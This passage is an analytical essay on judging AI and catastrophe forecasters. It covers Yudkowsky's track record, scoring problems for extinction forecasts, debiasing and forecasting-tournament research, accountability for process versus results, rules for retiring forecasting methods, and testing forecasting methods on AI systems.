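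Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who strongly disliked Garfinkel's post, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but still thought people should take his general direction seriously. In Ngo's view, "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who develops new ideas. This argument supports considering Yudkowsky's ideas more than it supports trusting his probabilities. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent other causes of extinction matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the chance is 50%.

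Zitron conceded less. Heer reports that when Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. Luu had found wrong predictions from as late as November 2025, and most of the later ones were untestable or not yet due. Zitron also told Vanity Fair that language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry without "insane financialization", but nobody can check that figure until he says which revenue to exclude.

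The scorecard includes no reply from Aschenbrenner. Its reviewer gave him no credit for forecasting revenue of about $100 billion a year, because companies were well short of that in spring 2026. According to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so that judgement may already need changing.

In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel also conceded faults in its method but kept its conclusion. Garfinkel admitted using the first examples that came to mind without telling readers, and doing too little to defend the main claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky. Garfinkel said that one example might have to be removed, but still saw a pattern of dramatic overconfidence. The two clear misses give that conclusion some support, though not enough to establish a pattern.

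### Why catastrophe forecasts are hard to score

If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the people who predicted it, so any record of extinction forecasts will favour the optimists. Even if the true chance of extinction in the next decade is 30%, a forecaster who says 1% will score better than one who says 30% whenever people survive to compare them.

| Forecast | Squared error if humanity survives | Squared error if it doesn't | Average over both |
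|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The first forecaster gave the correct probability of extinction and so has the better average score across possible outcomes. But reviewers exist only if humanity survives, so every review will favour the second forecaster, who gave extinction a lower probability.

Betting doesn't settle these disputes. Yudkowsky has bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that the world will end by 2030. Nobody can pay out after the world ends, so the person betting on doom has to receive the money in advance, which makes the bet much like a loan. Someone might accept it because they want the cash now, so the odds reveal little about how likely they think doom is.

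A warning about AI, like one about famine, can also prevent the disaster it describes. Suppose a forecaster warns of a 20% risk, and governments respond with rules that reduce it to 5%. The disaster probably won't happen with or without the rules, so no one can tell from its absence whether the warning was right. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought he could only lose by naming dates in public, because if he is right, everyone dies, and if he is wrong, people ignore the next warning. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky already runs that risk because he is famous for predicting doom.

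Safe years teach little when the annual risk is small. If the risk each year is p, the chance of n safe years in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of ten safe years is about 90% if the annual risk is 1%, and about 35% if it is 10%. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should still give the higher one a 28% chance after ten safe years. It would take 31 safe years to bring that below 5%, or more than 300 if the two possible risks were instead 1% and 0.1%.

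Bolder forecasts are easier to test. If one person puts the chance of extinction within five years at 90% and another puts it at 5%, the first gives survival a 10% chance and the second gives it 95%. Some philosophers would object that survivors can't treat their own survival as evidence, because they could never have observed anything else. That objection doesn't apply to disasters that leave most people alive, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity.

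Jotto999 wanted people who predict catastrophe to first show that they could accurately forecast the next few years. Such a test would expose general overconfidence, but in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

The calculation for safe years also assumes a constant risk, which hardly anyone who fears AI believes in. Many expect the danger to begin only when AI surpasses human researchers, and they can fairly say that earlier safe years prove nothing. But unless they say beforehand how to recognise that point, they can keep postponing it as long as nothing goes wrong.

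## Practices that make forecasters revise their methods

Experts keep faulty methods for different reasons, so a practice that addresses one reason may not address another. Kahneman and his colleague already received regular results for their officer candidates, so more statistics would probably not have helped them, while a specialist who waits five years for each outcome has too few statistics.

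### Explaining how the opposite could happen

In the firefighter experiments, people's explanations for a belief led them to keep it after the researchers had withdrawn the evidence. Anderson's *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories* describes two remedies. In counterexplanation, people explain how the opposite could be true. Inoculation is meant to protect them before they form the belief.

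In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared this kind of exercise with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One of their two experiments examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction did. A desire to please the researchers can't easily explain the result, because the instruction to be fair made their wishes more obvious. Most people probably think they are being fair already, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do.

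The exercise also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen, and found that the number influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it. A forecaster's own previous date may also act as an anchor, so an AI forecaster could list reasons the old date is wrong before choosing a new one.

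The port planner could have done this in 2010 by supposing that traffic would stop growing and asking why, which might have brought the rival port to mind. In a real example from *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), forecasters had to say whether investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong views read the question as "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best forecasters thought of several other ways the polonium could have got there and gave a higher probability, and the investigators did find evidence of it.

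Explaining how the opposite outcome could happen gives a forecaster a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show how much doubt is right. Every story can come to seem likely, as with the scenarios for Canada's break-up, so a forecaster who tries this should still check that the probabilities add up to 1.

### Tournaments and training

Forecasting tournaments address the shortage of feedback. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a contest in which five university teams forecast world events. Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 2,000 people, who gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The questions stayed open for about three months on average.

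Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, present tournaments as an answer to the defences that political experts used when their predictions failed. A deadline rules out the defence that a forecast was "only late", and because forecasters state probabilities, their scores already give them some credit for doubt. Tetlock adds that nobody in a tournament can excuse a bad forecast by saying that their own discipline was right. An economist who says that the economics was right but the Greek government was less intelligent than expected still gets a bad score, because the question was about what Greece would do.

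*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The table shows second-year scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period a question was open. The scores use Brier's original scale, on which forecasting 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

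| Forecasters | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.32 |
| In teams, trained | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters, in teams | 0.19 |

Training improved the score by about 8% for people working alone and 12% for teams. This is a large gain from 45 minutes of training, especially since some of the "untrained" group had taken a different course the year before. The benefit was less consistent at other times. In the first week of a question, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38).

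After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, together in teams. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the superforecasters had only been lucky.

But the study measured accuracy, so it can't show whether anybody gave up a method because it had failed. The training taught a method to people who mostly had no published theory to defend, which is easier than persuading an economist to abandon a model she has used for twenty years.

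Taking part in forecasting tournaments may also soften political opinions. Good Judgment summarises a study by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes of a two-year tournament about American domestic events. Active forecasters had less polarised policy preferences than non-forecasters and also thought their opponents were more moderate. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), suggests that this is because tournaments make people turn stark claims into probabilities and then check them. Harford's *Why good forecasters become better people* (2018) draws the conclusion in its title, which goes too far because people with extreme views may tire sooner of a contest that penalises certainty. Someone with moderate opinions about trade can also still refuse to give up a model of it.

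### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Forecasters who must justify a forecast might think harder about it or only prepare better excuses. The timing of the demand for justification makes a large difference. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), 325 people wrote down their thoughts on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to justify their views to a stranger whose politics they didn't know. Raters scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7, much as in the study of Tetlock's experts.

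People who wrote their thoughts before taking a position scored an average of 2.05 if they expected to justify themselves and 1.56 if they didn't. Among people who had already taken a position, expecting to justify themselves lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39, and they used the time to collect reasons why they were right. People who knew the listener's politics and had not yet taken a position moved their opinions towards the listener's.

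Complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate, and all these scores are low. Still, the experiment suggests that asking experts to explain a failed forecast is a poor way to change their minds, because they committed to their views long ago. An organisation would probably do better to question them before they publish, without revealing which answer it hopes for.

Organisations also have to decide whether to judge people by their results or by their process, meaning how well they reasoned. Many researchers have preferred to judge the process, because judging results seems unfair when luck plays a large part. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when being answerable to others reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. A later chapter, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describes the experimental case for judging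 the process but also notes what that case overlooks.

In the tournament's fourth season, the Good Judgment Project compared judging forecasters by their accuracy with judging them by their process. The comparison involved 1,850 forecasters and more than 130 questions. One group was told that only accuracy counted. A second was scored on good forecasting habits, such as updating often, and on how useful other forecasters found its members' written explanations. A third group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and process. All three groups had the same training.

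| What the score rewarded | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The gap between the results and process groups was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it grew during the season. It was even smaller for individual forecasters. Rewarding good explanations seems to have made the process group better at explaining. Its explanations were the most persuasive, but readers who followed them improved no more than readers who followed the other groups' explanations. The process group also finished last, even though it applied the recommended techniques more diligently and people who used those techniques were more accurate in every group.

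These forecasters got clear results several times a month. For a specialist who gets one every five years, judging by results would mostly reward luck. Welton Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that were highly random or politically charged, and sometimes made it worse. Forecasting AI timelines is both highly random and politically charged. AI forecasters therefore have to answer mainly for their process until results arrive, but somebody should test whether the approved process produces accurate forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, recommended such testing to American intelligence agencies, which rated their analysts' reasoning without knowing whether the highly rated analysts forecast any better.

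### A record that can count against a method

Tetlock and Mellers also wanted agencies to say in advance how much different patterns of evidence would change their minds, and to ask their critics to do the same. The reviewer of Aschenbrenner's essay did this for one verdict.

The record for an AI timeline model should list the model's inputs separately from the forecasts that depend on them. The following invented example is for a model that extrapolates the growth of AI's time horizon until it reaches a threshold.

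| Entry | What the team writes in January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Input | Computing power for training grows threefold a year (75% likely) or twofold (25%) |
| Forecast if threefold | The time horizon grows 1.7-fold each quarter, with an 80% range of 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Forecast if twofold | It grows 1.4-fold each quarter, with an 80% range of 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Rival method | Recent growth continues whatever happens to computing power: 1.5-fold, with an 80% range of 1.2 to 2.0 |
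| Threshold | AI can replace a company's programmers once it completes tasks of 170 hours |
| Drop the growth method if | Three of six quarterly results miss the range on the same side |
| Drop the threshold if | A year after AI passes 170 hours, a named panel finds that leading companies still depend on human programmers |

Suppose the time horizon grows only 1.2-fold in the first quarter. If computing power grew at the threefold rate, the result falls below the range and counts as a miss for the method. If computing power grew at the twofold rate, the result is inside the range, so the method passes and the error was in the team's input. Without the second forecast, the team could blame computing power afterwards, and nobody could check whether its slower growth was enough to explain the miss. The team should also record whose measurements of computing power will count.

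The team can't keep blaming its inputs if the slower rate keeps occurring. It gave that rate a 25% chance. If that were right, the slower rate would occur in four or more of six independent quarters only about 4% of the time, so if it does occur that often, the team is probably choosing its inputs badly. Computing power tends to grow at a similar rate from one quarter to the next, which makes the evidence weaker than it would be if the quarters were independent, but it still points to a fault in the procedure.

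The rival method helps to interpret a miss. If results fall short of both forecasts in the same quarter, something unusual may have slowed everyone down. If they fall short of only the team's forecast, that excuse is much weaker. Both methods can share a fault, though, so it helps to choose a rival that makes different assumptions. Opponents who work together, as in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, are more likely to find such a rival than a team working alone.

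The threshold has its own rule because the quarterly results can't test it. A team could predict the time horizon perfectly for years and still be wrong about what AI can do when the horizon reaches 170 hours.

### The cost of revising too readily

A rule for retiring a method can also be too strict. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes how people err when conditions keep changing, either by following the rules too closely or by straying too far from them. A rule for retiring a method has to balance these two errors.

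Suppose a sound method's results fall above its 80% range one time in ten and below it one time in ten. A faulty method overestimates growth, so its results fall below the range half the time and never above it. These are the chances of dropping each method over six independent quarters under three possible rules.

| Drop the method after | Sound method | Faulty method |
|---|---|---|
| Any miss | 74% | 98% |
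| Two misses on the same side | 22% | 89% |
| Three misses on the same side | 3% | 66% |

If 80 of 100 methods are sound, the first rule discards about 59 of them along with all 20 faulty ones. The third rule discards about three sound methods but keeps seven faulty ones. The best rule depends on how much harm a bad forecast does and how good the replacement is. The team should choose a rule before the results come in, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one that saves its model.

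Six quarters is also a long time in AI, since a record begun in January 2027 would not be complete until mid-2028, when Kokotajlo expects automated coders to arrive. The team could add other measures, such as revenue, but these tend to rise and fall together.

Tetlock and Mellers use the term "accountability ping-pong" for what can happen to an organisation that reacts to each failure in turn. American intelligence agencies missed the attacks of September 2001, and critics said they had failed to connect the dots. The agencies then wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and critics said they had connected too many dots.

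Suppose an agency watches 100 governments, of which 20 will collapse. With a low threshold for warnings, it catches 16 collapses and raises 32 false alarms. After complaints about the false alarms, it raises the threshold, and then catches only 10 collapses with 11 false alarms. The agency has changed which mistakes it makes without getting better at telling stable governments from unstable ones, and the next missed collapse will probably lead it to lower the threshold again. Someone forecasting AI progress who moves every predicted date earlier after an impressive model and later after a disappointing one may be doing the same.

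Forecasters can adjust a forecast every week while keeping the same method. Tetlock says that good forecasters might move a candidate's chances from 60% to 58% and later to 63% as news arrives, because most news is minor. But someone who also changes the method every few weeks never collects enough results from any one method to judge it. A team that retires a method can keep scoring it in the background, which takes little work and will show if the decision was a mistake.

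### Testing methods on AI forecasters

AI systems can now produce far more results than a human forecaster can. Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Most of these are specialised systems from start-ups, but Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

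Researchers could therefore give the same AI two methods, such as starting from a base rate and extending a trend, and run both on thousands of questions. The AI has no career to protect and needn't see its earlier answers. Suppose the gap between the methods is as small as in MacKay's example, 0.01 points per question against typical luck of 0.1. Over 2,500 unrelated questions, luck typically moves the average difference by

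0.1 / √2,500 = 0.002

so the better method would almost certainly come out ahead. A human who answered 50 questions a year would need fifty years.

Such tests can discredit a sensible-looking method. Metaculus refined one AI's instructions until its forecasts came closer to those of the site's human crowd. On about 350 new questions in late 2025, the refined instructions did worse than the original ones, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71.

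Researchers can score an AI's forecasts immediately if they use old questions, but the answers may leak. Its training data may cover the event, or its search engine may return a later article with the wrong date. Instructing it to ignore this information doesn't solve the problem. Leaks can also favour one method over another, because a method that tells the AI to search widely will find more leaked answers and look better for that reason alone. Questions about the future avoid these leaks, but researchers have to wait for the answers.

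A method that works on ordinary questions may also fail on conditional ones, such as how fast AI will improve if computing power grows more slowly. The invented record depends on such forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

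The institute is also studying causes with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. The game is much simpler than the real world, but it could show how much less accurate an AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

Long-range forecasts remain the hardest to test, since accuracy on thousands of questions about the next three months is little evidence of accuracy about 2040. AI progress may be a special case even in the short run. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's solution, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts doubt that these misses amount to a real pattern. If the pattern is real, a method could pass every test on elections and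 exchange rates and still predict AI advances later than they happen.
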